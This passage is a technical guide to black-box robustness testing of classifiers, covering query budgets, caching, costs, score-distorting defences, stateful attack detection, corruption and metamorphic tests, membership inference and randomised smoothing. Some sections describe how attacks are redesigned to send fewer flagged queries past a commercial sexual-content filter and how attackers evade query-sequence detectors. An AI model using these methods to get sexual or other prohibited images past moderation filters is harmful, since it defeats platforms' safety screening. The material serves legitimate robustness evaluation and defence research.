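An attack can use 300 queries on one image and 10,000 on the next, and its code does not always report the number. In the forum thread *Number of times model was queried by black-box evasion attacks*, a maintainer of the Adversarial Robustness Toolbox wrote that the library's black-box attacks had no counter for this, and sketched one that adds up the batch sizes. Every query passes through the wrapper, so the wrapper is the best place to count. It can also stop the attack and save the best result:

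```python
class BudgetSpent(Exception):
    pass

class CountedModel:
    def __init__(self, model, budget):
        self.model, self.budget = model, budget

    def start(self, original, label):        # call before each image
        self.original, self.label = original, label
        self.used, self.best, self.best_distance = 0, None, np.inf

    def __call__(self, x):
        batch = x[:self.budget - self.used]  # only what the budget allows
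        if len(batch) == 0:
            raise BudgetSpent
        scores = self.model(batch)
        self.used += len(batch)
        for image, row in zip(batch, scores):
            distance = np.abs(image - self.original).max()
            if row.argmax() != self.label and distance < self.best_distance:
                self.best, self.best_distance = image.copy(), distance
        if len(batch) < len(x):
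            raise BudgetSpent
        return scores
```

The tester calls `start`, runs the attack in a `try` block that catches `BudgetSpent`, and then reads `best`. The counter counts each image in a batch as one query. With a budget of 10,000 and batches of 64, the first 156 batches use 9,984 queries, and the wrapper evaluates only 16 images of the next batch before it stops the attack.

The sketch keeps the misclassified image with the smallest L∞ distance because the budget can run out partway through an attack. If HopSkipJump stops in the middle of its probes, about half of the images it has just sent still get the correct label, so the last one may be useless. The attack has succeeded if the saved image's distance is at most ε. For a remote model, the tester should also count failed requests, since the provider may still charge for a request that times out.

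TextAttack has a similar limit. According to its *Goal Functions API Reference*, the user can set a `query_budget`, which is infinite by default, and each set of results shows whether the search ended because the budget ran out.

### When a cache helps and when it misleads

A cache stores each input with its output and answers repeated queries from memory. Morris and colleagues measured its effect on two attacks, using 100 film-review sentences and the language model BERT-base as the classifier. A genetic algorithm made an average of 1,029 queries per sentence, of which the cache answered 736, leaving 293 for the classifier. The other attack averaged 3,745 queries per sentence, of which the cache answered 3,080, leaving 665. The cache could answer so many because searches of this kind often return to a sentence they have already tried.

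Random perturbations of an image almost never repeat exactly, so a cache saves fewer queries when an attack uses them. But if the service accepts only whole-number pixel values, two slightly different arrays can round to the same image, so the cache should compare images after rounding.

A cache gives wrong results when the model's outputs are random. Suppose a model misclassifies a borderline image 5% of the time. The cache stores whichever answer comes first. If that answer is wrong, every later check returns it, and the image is counted as an adversarial example even though the model normally classifies it correctly. The tester should turn the cache off for such a model, and should always bypass it for the final check.

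Caching can also distort an estimate of how many queries a real attacker would need. The genetic algorithm uses 1,029 queries per sentence without a cache and 293 with one. If the tester runs several attacks on the same inputs and keeps the cache between them, the later attacks reuse some answers that a new attacker would have to get from the model. To estimate an attacker's query count, the tester should empty the cache before each attack and report both the queries requested and the queries that reached the model.

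### What a test costs

A test of 1,000 images with up to 10,000 queries each can take 10 million queries. At 50 milliseconds per query, one after another, that is 500,000 seconds, or 5.8 days. Most tests need fewer, because an attack can stop when it succeeds. If an attack succeeds on a share $s$ of $n$ images, using $\bar{q}$ queries on average, and spends the whole budget $B$ on the others, the total is

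$$Q = n\,\big[\,s\,\bar{q} + (1-s)\,B\,\big]$$

The table applies this formula with an assumed price of $1 per 1,000 images. The last two rows use the ResNet-50 results given earlier for RayS and Square Attack.

| Case | Queries | Time, one at a time | Price |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every image uses the full budget | 10,000,000 | 5.8 days | $10,000 |
| 20% of images break, after 1,000 queries on average | 8,200,000 | 4.7 days | $8,200 |
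| RayS, 99.8% success, 574 queries on average | 593,000 | 8.2 hours | $593 |
| Square Attack, 100% success, 73 queries on average | 73,000 | 1 hour | $73 |

Robust models take by far the most queries to test, because nearly all the queries go to images on which the attack never succeeds. A tester who knows only the average query count from a paper on undefended networks could underestimate the number of queries needed by a factor of 100.

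Batching queries shortens the test. Square Attack cannot batch its queries for a single image, but it can attack 64 images in parallel and send one query for each in the same batch. If a batch takes 200 milliseconds, 10 million queries take 8.7 hours. Similarly, on a machine with several graphics processors, TextAttack starts one process per processor and gives each a different sample. Neither approach lowers the price if the service charges per image, and if the service accepts only ten images a second, 10 million queries take 11.6 days however they are batched.

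Testing 200 images instead of 1,000 cuts the number of queries by about four fifths but increases the sampling error. For a robust accuracy near 50%, the error grows from about ±3 percentage points to about ±7.

### Queries that raise an alarm

This arithmetic treats all queries as equally expensive. Debenedetti, Carlini and Tramèr (2023), in *Evading Black-box Classifiers Without Breaking Eggs*, argue that they are not when the model is a security filter. A platform that screens uploads will let thousands of harmless pictures through, but it may suspend an account after a few that its filter flags as prohibited. They write the attacker's cost as

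$$\text{cost} = Q_{\text{total}}\, c_0 + Q_{\text{flagged}}\, c_{\text{flagged}}$$

where $c_0$ is the basic cost of any query and $c_{\text{flagged}}$ is the extra cost when the filter flags it. Flagged queries are those that still get the label the attacker wants to escape.

Debenedetti and colleagues ran existing attacks on an ImageNet ResNet-50, treating each image's original class as flagged. The table shows the median number of queries each attack needed to reach a median distance of 10 in L2 or 8/255 in L∞.

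| Attack | Norm | All queries | Flagged queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boundary Attack | L2 | 4,555 | 3,843 (84%) |
| HopSkipJump | L2 | 1,752 | 953 (54%) |
| HopSkipJump | L∞ | 3,591 | 1,789 (50%) |
| RayS | L∞ | 328 | 244 (74%) |

Close to half of HopSkipJump's queries are flagged because it sends most of its probes from the boundary. RayS has a higher percentage of flagged queries but far fewer in total, so the count is more informative than the percentage.

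Debenedetti and colleagues then redesigned several attacks to make fewer flagged queries but more queries overall. Against a commercial detector of sexual images, ordinary RayS made 225 queries, 172 of them flagged, to reach a median distance of 32/255. The redesigned version made 311, with 79 flagged. By the formula, the redesigned version has a lower total cost whenever $c_{\text{flagged}}$ is more than about 0.92 times $c_0$. Debenedetti and colleagues estimate from the published rules of Facebook and Twitter that the real ratio of $c_{\text{flagged}}$ to $c_0$ is 1,000 or more. The increase in total queries is much larger in L2, where their attacks needed at least 350 times as many.

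*Rewriting the Budget* (2025) extends the idea to any ratio between the two costs and minimises the total. *Taking off the Rose-Tinted Glasses* (2024) objects that even a few hundred flagged queries are enough to alert a defender, which seems right for a platform that suspends accounts after ten violations. Debenedetti and colleagues' advice to report total and flagged queries separately is useful for testers, because readers can then apply their own costs.

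### Rounded and noisy scores

Some services alter the scores they return, either for tidiness or to hinder attacks. Rounding is the simplest case. In the earlier finite-difference example, the model gave a photograph 0.70 for "cat" and 0.25 for "dog", and the attack raised and then lowered one red value by 0.0001:

| Red value | Exact scores, cat and dog | Exact margin | Scores to two decimals | Rounded margin |
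|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raised | 0.69999, 0.25001 | −0.44998 | 0.70, 0.25 | −0.45 |
| Lowered | 0.70001, 0.24999 | −0.45002 | 0.70, 0.25 | −0.45 |

The exact margins differ by 0.00004, which gives the correct derivative of 0.2, but the rounded margins are equal, so the estimate from them is zero. At this rate of change, neither score would change in its second decimal until the red value moved by about 0.05, or 13 of 255 levels, which is more than a budget of 8/255 allows.

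Random noise has a similar effect. If the service adds noise with a standard deviation of 0.01 to each score, the derivative estimate has a standard deviation of 100, while the true value is 0.2. The attack would have to repeat the pair of queries 250,000 times to reduce the error to the size of the true value.

Attacks that make larger changes are less affected. One square in Square Attack can alter hundreds of pixels, and a perturbation that moves the scores from 0.70 and 0.25 to 0.62 and 0.33 is easy to detect despite rounding or noise of this size. Rounding pixel values spoils HopSkipJump's probes and also hampers RayS. Debenedetti and colleagues had to make RayS's distance searches much coarser for the commercial detector, which accepts only whole-number pixel values. They suspect this is why the detector was much harder to fool than their research models.

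### Scores that point the wrong way

A defender can also change the scores to mislead an attack. *Adversarial Attack on Attackers* (Chen, Huang and colleagues, 2022) introduces a layer, called AAA, that alters the scores after the network computes them. The top class stays the same, but within set intervals its reported lead over the runner-up grows as the true lead shrinks. After 2,500 queries of Square Attack at 8/255, a CIFAR-10 network's accuracy was 80.59% with this layer and 0.09% without it.

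An attacker who suspects this can simply keep the changes that make the reported lead grow. Fu, Guo and Luo (2026), in *Dashed Line Defense*, modified Square Attack to switch between the two rules whenever it got stuck, and AAA lost most of its effect. Their own defence tries to mislead both rules. It divides the possible leads into intervals of length $\tau$. For a true lead that exceeds the start $b$ of its interval by $r$, it reports one of two values:

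$$\text{rising line: } b + h\tau + (1-h)\,r \qquad\qquad \text{falling line: } b + h\tau - h\,r$$

Narrow bands of $r$ alternate between the two lines, so both appear dashed in a plot of reported against true leads. In the experiments, $\tau$ = 6, $h$ = 0.3 and each band covers 2% of an interval. As an attack reduces the true lead from 3.06 to 2.94 and then to 2.82, the reported lead goes from 0.88 to 3.86 and then to 0.95. An attack that accepts only a smaller reported lead stays at a true lead of 3.06, because every image closer to the boundary has a larger reported lead, unless a single step crosses the boundary.

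Fu and colleagues tested this on 1,000 ImageNet images that the networks had classified correctly, with a budget of ε = 0.05 and 2,500 queries. The table shows the remaining accuracy of a WideResNet-50, in percent, under Square Attack and three adapted versions of it. "Input noise" is a defence that adds random noise to each image before the network classifies it.

| Version of Square Attack | No defence | Input noise | AAA, linear | AAA, sine | Dashed lines |
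|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 1.6 | 53.3 | 73.4 | 52.4 | 72.3 |
| Reverses its rule when stuck | 5.9 | 55.7 | 22.2 | 36.8 | 71.9 |
| Accepts worse scores half the time | 36.4 | 53.1 | 70.8 | 55.8 | 64.8 |
| Accepts worse scores less and less often | 58.1 | 56.2 | 61.9 | 55.9 | 60.9 |
| Lowest result | 1.6 | 53.1 | 22.2 | 36.8 | 60.9 |

The configurations shown as dashed lines have the best worst-case results. The input noise also made the network misclassify 4.2% of the images before any attack, whereas the other layers never change a label.

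Fu and colleagues considered choosing between the lines at random, but an attacker could then repeat a query until both values appeared and follow the larger one. They put the average at five queries if both lines are equally likely. It should be three, as with tossing a coin until both faces have come up, so the random version is weaker than they estimate. A tester whose wrapper caches results would never find this weakness, because every repeat would return the stored value.

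Javeri, Hezareh and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Black-Box Score-Based Query Attacks via Gradient Confusion*, propose a defence called gradient confusion. For each query, it computes the gradients of the logits with respect to the input. It then searches for probabilities that are close to the true ones but would lead an attacker to estimate a gradient pointing away from the real one. The defence keeps the top class unchanged and adds about 15% to the computing time. Because it needs the network's gradients, only someone with access to the network's internals can install it.

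The table gives attack success rates on a CIFAR-10 ResNet-18 with 1,000 queries per image. The last column gives the lowest success rate under any of four earlier defences.

| Attack | No defence | Gradient confusion | Best earlier defence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Square Attack, L∞ | 99.4% | 30.7% | 43.4% |
| Square Attack, L2 | 87.8% | 4.2% | 9.8% |
| Bandits, L∞ | 98.0% | 28.1% | 25.1% |
| Bandits, L2 | 82.7% | 0.9% | 3.3% |
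| SignHunter, L∞ | 99.0% | 14.5% | 21.1% |
| BruSLe, which changes only a few pixels | 79.8% | 38.6% | 51.8% |

Results on an ImageNet vision transformer were less favourable. Square Attack in L∞ succeeded on 33.8% of images, compared with 26.7% against AAA. Javeri and colleagues also tried two adapted attacks on this model, and the better one succeeded on 30.1%. This is weak evidence of resistance to a determined attacker, because the unadapted Square Attack had done better. One of the adapted attacks averages ten answers to the same query, which just wastes queries when the defence always returns the same answer.

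The defense also distorts the probabilities that honest users receive. On ImageNet, the absolute changes summed to 0.58 on average, equivalent to moving 29 percentage points of probability between classes. AAA's average was 0.28.

### The decision boundary stays where it was

Robust accuracy depends only on predicted labels. A layer that changes scores but never labels therefore does not change the true robust accuracy, but it can raise the robust accuracy measured with a score-based attack from 1.6% to over 60%. This resembles gradient masking, except that the scores, rather than the gradients, become useless to the attack.

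Fu and colleagues acknowledge that their defence does nothing against label-only attacks. One such attack, RayS, fooled an undefended ResNet-50 on nearly every image at the same ε. The WideResNet-50 is a different network, but RayS would probably fool it on most images well within the 2,500 queries that Fu and colleagues allowed, with or without the defence.

A tester should run at least one label-only attack and one transfer attack on any model that returns scores, and keep the worst result for each image. If the label-only attack succeeds on many images where a good score-based attack failed, something is probably disturbing the scores. If the owner can turn off the layer that disturbs them, the tester can report separate results for the model alone and for the system that users query.

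Defenders reply that worst-case robustness was never their goal. Chen and colleagues, who built AAA, acknowledge that it does not improve worst-case robustness and that it would raise the robust accuracy measured by AutoAttack "in an undesirable manner". They aim to stop people who attack a deployed service through its scores. They argue that such attackers rarely have the data for a good substitute model, and that label-only attacks need thousands of queries, while score-based attacks need dozens.

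This is a fair defence of a more limited goal. An attacker who has to switch from Square Attack to RayS needs about eight times as many queries on an ordinary ResNet-50, which is a real obstacle if the service also limits or monitors queries. Otherwise, the switch adds perhaps half a minute per image.

### Detecting a sequence of queries

Monitoring works because attack queries resemble one another. When Square Attack recolours a 13 × 13 pixel square in a 224 × 224 image, at least 99.6% of the pixels stay the same. *Stateful Detection of Black-Box Adversarial Attacks* (2019) proposed recording past queries and looking for such runs of near-identical images.

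*Enhancing Stateful Detection of Adversarial Attacks with Soft-labels' Temporality* (Lee, Fang and Chang, 2026) describes how later detectors differ from the original design, which compares queries from the same account, so an attacker with several accounts can avoid it. Blacklight computes short fingerprints from parts of each image and compares them with fingerprints from all users. Another method ignores similarity between queries and flags accounts that send many images whose top two class probabilities are almost equal, since such images lie near a decision boundary.

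Checking only for similar queries causes false alarms, for example when a security camera submits nearly identical frames. Lee and colleagues therefore also check how the scores change over time. An attacker chooses each query based on earlier scores, so the scores should follow a pattern that those of ordinary frames lack. In one test, their detector found all the attack sequences and wrongly flagged 6% of harmless ones, while an earlier detector found 97% and wrongly flagged 42%. Even 6% is a lot for a busy service, since a million harmless sequences would produce 60,000 false alarms.

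Attackers can try to evade detection by making their queries less alike, but they then usually need more queries or get less accurate information from each. Defenders can respond by flagging weaker similarities, which produces more false alarms. Transfer attacks largely avoid this kind of detection because they may send the target only one image, leaving no sequence to detect.

Detection can end a test run early. If the service blocks the account after 400 queries, the images that remain unbroken have not withstood a 10,000-query attack, and counting them as robust would inflate the result. The tester should record when the block occurred and which images the attack had finished. A better approach is to agree on the test with the service's owner beforehand and run it twice, once with detection off to measure the model, and once with it on to measure how many queries an attacker could make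 before the service reacts.

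## Audits other than attacks that need only queries

Most attacks choose each query based on earlier answers, but in many other audits the tester can prepare every input in advance, send them all through the wrapper and analyse the outputs afterwards. Such audits can measure how well a model performs on foggy images, whether it treats equivalent inputs alike, or how much its outputs reveal about its training data.

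### Natural corruptions

Corruption tests measure the effect of blur, noise, bad weather and other damage that occurs without an attacker. ImageNet-C, a standard benchmark for image classifiers, applies 15 types of corruption at five levels of severity, and COCO-C is a corrupted dataset for object detectors (*Suppress and Diversify* (2026) uses both). With a wrapped classifier, a test of this kind takes a few lines:

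```python
def sweep(model, images, labels, perturb, levels):
    curve = []
    for level in levels:
        altered = np.stack([perturb(image, level) for image in images])
        predicted = model(altered).argmax(axis=1)
        curve.append((predicted == labels).mean())
    return curve
```

A sweep produces a curve of accuracy against severity. With 30 levels and 1,000 images, it takes 30,000 queries, far fewer than the 10 million that an attack may need. But the number of queries multiplies when several settings vary together. In an example from checkmaite's *NRTK Tutorial*, three settings with five values each require 125 passes over the dataset.

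NRTK (2026), the Natural Robustness Toolkit, generates realistic corruptions for computer vision, including satellite and aerial imaging. It comes from the same US defence programme as MAITE, the set of standard interfaces described earlier. Kitware (2026), the company whose engineers present the toolkit, notes that testers often have to verify performance claims without seeing the model or its training data. NRTK can simulate the optics and electronics of a camera as well as the weather:

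| Condition | What the tester varies |
|---|---|
| Haze, fog or snow | Strength of the haze, optionally with a map of distances |
| Rain on the lens | Number and size of the drops |
| Vibration | Amplitude of the jitter |
| Poor focus | Strength of the blur |
| A cheaper sensor | Pixel spacing, bits per pixel |
| Turbulent air | Strength of the turbulence |

Adapters listed in NRTK's *MAITE Interoperability* turn any of these into a MAITE augmentation for image classification or object detection. The model, dataset and metric stay the same across tests.

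RichardWebster and Veenhuis, in *How to Stress-Test Your AI Models Without Collecting New Data*, run the object detector YOLOv11 on a drone photograph at 30 haze strengths from 0 to 2.7. They score it by mean average precision (mAP), which runs from 0 to 1 and penalises missed objects and false detections. The score starts at 1, falls almost in a straight line and reaches zero near a strength of 2.5. The curve is noisier with water drops on the lens because the position of the drops matters as well as their number, so RichardWebster and Veenhuis advise repeating that test with several random seeds.

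The example illustrates the method, but a single photograph is weak evidence about the detector. In the clear image, the detector found 15 cars, five people, two trucks and one motorcycle. The mAP weights each class equally, so missing just the motorcycle lowers the score by 0.25.

The code for the haze sweep sets only the haze strength. According to NRTK's *Demonstrating Fog/Haze Perturbations*, haze without a distance map or a sky colour is effectively a loss of contrast across the whole image. The tutorial says foreground objects survived because a distance map puts the thickest fog at the horizon, but the sweep doesn't set one, so they probably survived because they were larger.

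Severity levels are a poor guide to how much accuracy a model will lose. In *VLM-RobustBench*, Saxena, Suglia and Minervini (2026) tested 11 vision-language models, which answer questions about images, under 133 corrupted settings. On one set of questions, mild glass blur lowered accuracy by 8.1 percentage points on average, while a severe loss of brightness lowered it by 1.6. Averages can also hide the worst cases. Most of the mild corruptions lowered each model's accuracy by at most one point on those questions, but one model lost more than a tenth of its accuracy in 13 of the 133 settings. Testers should therefore report a separate curve for each corruption. Comparing models by a shared severity number is also risky because the same nominal level may affect models differently, as *A Causally Grounded Taxonomy for Image Degradation Robustness Evaluation* (2026) points out.

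### Tests that need no correct label

The drone photograph had no labels, so RichardWebster and Veenhuis used the detector's own output on the clear image as the reference. Their curve therefore measures how stable the detections are, not how accurate they are. If the detector missed a car in the clear image but found it in the haze, the score would go down.

Metamorphic testing checks a relation between outputs. The tester changes an input in a way that should leave the output the same, or change it predictably, and checks whether it does. In the sketch above, passing the model's clean predictions as `labels` turns an accuracy test into a metamorphic one. The method also works for models that don't return classes. In *Robustness of Vision Foundation Models to Common Perturbations*, Liu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) studied six models that turn an image into an embedding, a list of numbers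 for other programs to use. They judged the models generally non-robust because ordinary edits, such as JPEG compression and contrast adjustment, altered the embeddings too much.

IBM built a testing tool, AITEST, largely on such relations. Aggarwal, Shaikh and colleagues (2021), in *Testing Framework for Black-box AI Models*, describe its inputs as a model behind a web interface and the data that trained it. AITEST connects to hosted models through a request template, much as Dreadnode's toolkit does. A test case can contain one input, a pair or a whole group:

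| Data | What the tool does | When the test fails |
|---|---|---|
| Tables | Changes only a protected attribute, such as race or gender | The label changes |
| Tables | Makes a small change to a record | The label changes |
| Tables | Compares rates of favourable decisions between groups | The ratio is outside a set range, by default 0.8 to 1.25 |
| Text | Adds typos or noise, changes adjectives, tense or voice, or paraphrases | The label changes |
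| Time series | Adds a tiny constant to every value | The forecast error rises too much |
| Time series | Shuffles records that carry timestamps | The forecast error rises too much |
| Time series | Adds ten times the range of the training data | The forecast error rises too little |

To paraphrase a sentence, AITEST translates it into 20 languages and back, then discards versions that have lost important nouns or verbs. The main result for pairs is the flip rate, the share of pairs whose two labels differ. If changing only the gender on 1,000 loan applications alters 30 decisions, the flip rate is 3%.

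The pair and group tests can give different results. A lender's model might use postcodes that are closely linked to race, but not race itself. It passes the pair test because changing the race column doesn't change any decisions. But if it approves 30% of one group and 50% of another, the ratio of approval rates is 0.6 and the model fails the group test.

For tabular data, AITEST trains a decision tree to imitate the model and generates realistic test records for every path through the tree. Its tests covered 50% more paths than random data. Compared with ordinary test data, they exposed robustness failures on about 45% more paths and individual fairness failures on about 16% more. These figures count paths in the imitation tree, so they measure how widely the tool searches, not how often customers encounter failures. Aggarwal and colleagues also report that the text tests found problems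 in all six client models they tried, but the paper omits the details because of client confidentiality.

A metamorphic test is reliable only if the relation it assumes holds. Saxena and colleagues found that turning an image upside down reduced accuracy more than 39 of their 42 severe corruptions did, but some of that drop may be legitimate, because a flip can change the right answer to a question about position. AITEST's last time-series test is similarly debatable, because it treats a model that adapts to a new level as faulty, although a sales forecast may be supposed to adapt. A classifier that gives every input the same label has a flip rate of zero, so these tests complement accuracy but can't replace it.

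### Whether a record was in the training data

Membership inference tests whether a model's outputs reveal that a record was in its training set. If everyone in the set had the same disease, learning that a person's record was included would reveal their diagnosis. Models tend to fit their training data better than new data, so the simplest version queries the model once per record and flags any record whose true label gets a high probability.

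*Membership Inference Attacks From First Principles* (Carlini, Chien and colleagues, 2021) showed that average accuracy is misleading for this audit. On equal numbers of CIFAR-10 images from inside and outside the training set, the simple attack was right about 60% of the time. But with a threshold strict enough to flag only 0.1% of the outside images, it identified none of the training images, because high confidence often just means that an image is easy to classify.

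Their own attack, LiRA, allows for each record's difficulty. The tester trains many "shadow" models resembling the target, half with the record and half without it. For each model, the tester converts the probability $p$ of the true label to $\phi(p) = \log\frac{p}{1-p}$, which roughly follows a normal distribution. After fitting one normal curve to each half, the tester queries the target and computes

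$$\Lambda = \frac{\mathcal{N}(\phi(p);\ \mu_{\text{in}}, \sigma_{\text{in}}^2)}{\mathcal{N}(\phi(p);\ \mu_{\text{out}}, \sigma_{\text{out}}^2)}$$

where $\mathcal{N}$ is the height of the fitted curve. Suppose the target gives the true label a probability of 0.99, so $\phi$ = 4.6. If the shadow models average 5 with the record and 2 without it, and both curves have a standard deviation of 1, this output is about 27 times as likely for a model that trained on the record. For an easy image, both groups might average 5, and the same output would then be no evidence at all.

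With 256 shadow models, LiRA identified 8.4% of the CIFAR-10 training images while wrongly flagging 0.1% of the others. Each shadow model took about six minutes to train, so training all of them one after another would take roughly 26 hours. The attack only queries the target model, but it also needs data similar to the training data and a good idea of how the owner trained the model. *Membership Inference via Pairwise Likelihood Ratios* (Niu, Yun and colleagues, 2026) makes the same assumptions. Its attack also compares each record with reference records from outside the training set, which raises the share of members found by over 25% when false alarms must be rare.

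Even rare false alarms matter when few of the tested records are members. If a share $\pi$ of them are, the share of flagged records that really are members is

$$\text{precision} = \frac{\pi \cdot \text{TPR}}{\pi \cdot \text{TPR} + (1-\pi)\cdot \text{FPR}}$$

where TPR is the share of members flagged and FPR the share of non-members flagged. At LiRA's rates of 8.4% and 0.1%, precision is 99% if half the records are members, 90% if a tenth are, and 46% if one in a hundred is. Jebreel, Sánchez and Domingo-Ferrer (2026), in *A Critical Review on the Effectiveness and Privacy Threats of Membership Inference*, require 95% when a tenth are members, and also require a competitive model that is not badly overfitted and an affordable attack. They conclude that under realistic conditions these attacks are weak threats.

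*Revisiting the LiRA Membership Inference Attack Under Realistic Assumptions* (2026) reports that LiRA's precision drops substantially for models that generalise well, and that the few records flagged at the strictest thresholds vary from run to run. It recommends using LiRA to rank records by risk. Ranking suits an internal audit, where the owner already knows which records are members and wants to find the most exposed.

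The same error rates can disprove a formal privacy promise. Differential privacy limits how much any single record can influence the result of training. With privacy parameters $\varepsilon_p$ (unrelated to the perturbation budget) and $\delta_p$, the limit given in *Privacy in Theory, Bugs in Practice* (2026) is

$$\text{TPR} \le e^{\varepsilon_p}\,\text{FPR} + \delta_p$$

If the privacy guarantee holds with $\varepsilon_p$ = 1 and $\delta_p$ = 0.00001, no attack can flag more than about 0.27% of members at an FPR of 0.1%. A reliably measured rate of 8.4% would disprove the guarantee. As in a robustness test, a low rate would be inconclusive.

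### What stored predictions can answer

LiRA can work from one output of the target model per record, so the tester can collect the outputs once and never query the model again. For this audit, the black-box classifier in the Adversarial Robustness Toolbox (ART) needs only a table of recorded predictions. In ART's example, a network classifies records from the Nursery dataset, the code saves its outputs, and a random forest then learns to separate training records from others without further access to the network. The example's accuracy figures are unusable because the "non-members" in its final test come from the training data.

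A table of recorded outputs also suffices for corruption curves, metamorphic tests, and checks of adversarial images made in advance on a substitute model, as long as it includes outputs for the altered inputs. But Square Attack and HopSkipJump can't run on a table, because each new image depends on the model's previous outputs and the tester can't know in advance which images to record outputs for.

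When a service returns only labels, membership inference needs more queries. One method in *Label-Only Membership Inference Attacks* (2020) measures how often the label stays the same after random changes to a record. With 10,000 queries, its accuracy came within 4 percentage points of attacks that use confidences. ART's table lacks the labels for those altered copies unless the tester recorded them in advance.

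### What random trials can prove

Suppose a tester sends 1,000 random perturbations of an image and the model classifies all of them correctly. If the true failure rate were $q$, the chance of seeing no failures would be $(1-q)^{1000}$. Setting this to 5% gives the 95% upper bound:

$$q = 1 - 0.05^{1/1000} \approx 0.3\%$$

If none of $n$ trials fails, the 95% upper confidence bound on the failure rate is about $3/n$, so a bound of 0.01% takes about 30,000 queries. One failure in 1,000 trials would raise the bound from 0.3% to about 0.47%.

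The bound holds only for the distribution that produced the perturbations. If the tester used mild Gaussian noise, the bound doesn't cover fog, stronger noise or perturbations chosen by an attacker. The trials must also be independent. A thousand trials on one image bound the failure rate for that image, while one trial on each of a thousand randomly chosen images bounds the average failure rate over such images. A hundred trials on each of ten images don't count as a thousand independent trials of the model's general behaviour.

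Random trials miss adversarial examples because random changes mostly cancel out. In a linear model whose $d$ input values all have equal weight, moving every value by ε in the worst direction changes the score by an amount proportional to $d$, whereas choosing the signs at random typically changes it by an amount proportional to $\sqrt{d}$. The worst-case change is about 55 times the typical random change for a CIFAR-10 image, which has 3,072 values, and about 390 times for a 224 × 224 colour image.

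### Randomised smoothing

Random trials can nevertheless give a guarantee against every small perturbation, if the owner is willing to change the model. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, replace a classifier $f$ with a smoothed classifier $g$. To classify an image, $g$ adds Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to many copies, runs $f$ on each and returns the most common label. If $f$ gives that label with probability at least $p > 0.5$, then $g$ returns the same label for every perturbation with an L2 length below

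$$R = \sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p)$$

where $\Phi^{-1}$ is the inverse of the standard normal distribution function. For σ = 0.25 and $p$ = 0.99, $\Phi^{-1}(p)$ is 2.33 and the radius is 0.58.

The proof is based on the worst-case classifier. Perturbing the image by δ shifts the whole cloud of noisy copies by δ. Among all classifiers that give the label with probability $p$ before the shift, the probability falls most for one with a flat boundary at right angles to δ. Its probability after the shift is $\Phi(\Phi^{-1}(p) - \|\delta\|_2/\sigma)$. This is a lower bound for all the others, and it stays above one half as long as $\|\delta\|_2$ is below $R$.

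This argument needs no gradients and assumes nothing about $f$, so $f$ can be a random forest or a remote service. If the wrapper clips or rounds the noisy images, that step counts as part of $f$.

**The guarantee covers the smoothed classifier $g$, not the original model $f$.** $f$ may still misclassify an image inside the radius, because a small region where $f$ is wrong hardly affects a vote among widely scattered copies. Certifying a hosted model this way therefore doesn't show that its ordinary predictions are robust, and the owner has to deploy the vote to benefit from the certificate.

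With 100 noisy copies per image, the vote took 0.15 seconds per prediction on ImageNet and abstained on 12% of images. Noise with σ = 0.25 has a standard deviation of 64 pixel levels. An ordinary network may do badly under such noise and get a small radius or none, so Cohen and colleagues trained the underlying network on noisy images. Their smoothed ImageNet classifier had a standard accuracy of 67%, and it correctly classified 49% of test images with a certified radius of 0.5.

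The tester can't observe $p$ directly, so they must estimate a lower bound from samples. Cohen and colleagues use 100 noisy copies of each image to choose the label and 100,000 more to estimate the bound, with a 0.1% risk of error per image. *Enhanced Estimation Techniques for Certified Radii in Randomized Smoothing* (2025) still relies on this kind of sampling. Even if all 100,000 copies agree, the tester can certify a radius of at most about 0.95 at σ = 0.25. Testing 1,000 images this way takes about 100 million queries, ten times the maximum for the attacks costed earlier, and would cost about $100,000 at the same assumed price.

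## What framework independence gains and costs

A test that needs only predictions runs on any model with a working wrapper, because the attack code never touches the framework. Some libraries become framework-independent in a different way. They translate each framework's gradient calls into a common form, so that one gradient-based attack runs in PyTorch, TensorFlow and JAX. Developers call both designs "framework-agnostic", but they suit different models:

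| | Hiding the framework behind queries | Translating gradients |
|---|---|---|
| What the attack receives | Predictions | Predictions and gradients |
| Which models it reaches | Any model that returns predictions | Networks that the tester can load in a supported framework |
| Which preprocessing it covers | Everything behind the call | Only steps the framework can differentiate |
| Example | `BlackBoxClassifier` in the Adversarial Robustness Toolbox (ART) | Foolbox 3 |

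### How Foolbox translates gradients

The original Foolbox passed every array through NumPy. NumPy runs on the main processor, while neural networks usually run on a graphics card, so each attack step copied images to the card and gradients back. A batch of 64 colour images of 224 × 224 pixels takes up 38.5 megabytes as 32-bit numbers, and so does its gradient. An attack with 1,000 gradient steps would copy about 77 gigabytes. Much of the attack's own arithmetic also ran on the main processor.

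Rauber, Zimmermann and colleagues rewrote all the attacks for version 3 of Foolbox using EagerPy (*Foolbox Native*, 2020). An EagerPy tensor is a thin wrapper around the framework's own array. If the array came from PyTorch, calling `x.square()` runs PyTorch's square function, and the result stays on the graphics card.

Gradients were the hardest part to unify, according to Rauber and colleagues in the EagerPy paper. They adopted JAX's style, in which the caller supplies a function and gets back its value and its gradient, and they rebuilt this on top of PyTorch and TensorFlow. For the sum of squares at (1, 2, 3), EagerPy returns 14 and (2, 4, 6) in each framework. A one-step gradient attack then needs no framework-specific code:

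```python
import eagerpy as ep

def gradient_step(loss_fn, x, epsilon):
    x = ep.astensor(x)                        # PyTorch, TensorFlow or JAX
    _, grad = ep.value_and_grad(loss_fn, x)
    x = (x + epsilon * grad.sign()).clip(0, 1)
    return x.raw                              # back to the original type
```

The model inside `loss_fn` must still be a network in one of those three frameworks. EagerPy accepts NumPy arrays too, but it can't compute gradients for them because NumPy has no automatic differentiation.

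Rauber and colleagues write that the Adversarial Robustness Toolbox (ART) took its design from the original Foolbox and so has "the same performance trade-off", meaning that it gives up speed to support several frameworks. This is a competitor's assessment from 2020, and neither the Foolbox paper nor the EagerPy paper includes timings. ART's documentation now lists separate NumPy, PyTorch and TensorFlow versions of projected gradient descent (PGD). The PyTorch and TensorFlow versions presumably avoid the copying, but ART's developers must keep several implementations of one attack consistent.

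Copying matters much less for a hosted model, where a web request may take 50 milliseconds. A computer copies an uncompressed 224 × 224 image, which takes up 0.6 megabytes, to its graphics card in well under a millisecond.

### One attack implementation for every model

If the same code attacks a PyTorch model and a TensorFlow model, a gap between the models' scores cannot come from differences in how the attack was implemented. Rauber and colleagues argue that Foolbox users therefore get "comparable results". The size of this benefit depends on how much implementations of the same attack differ.

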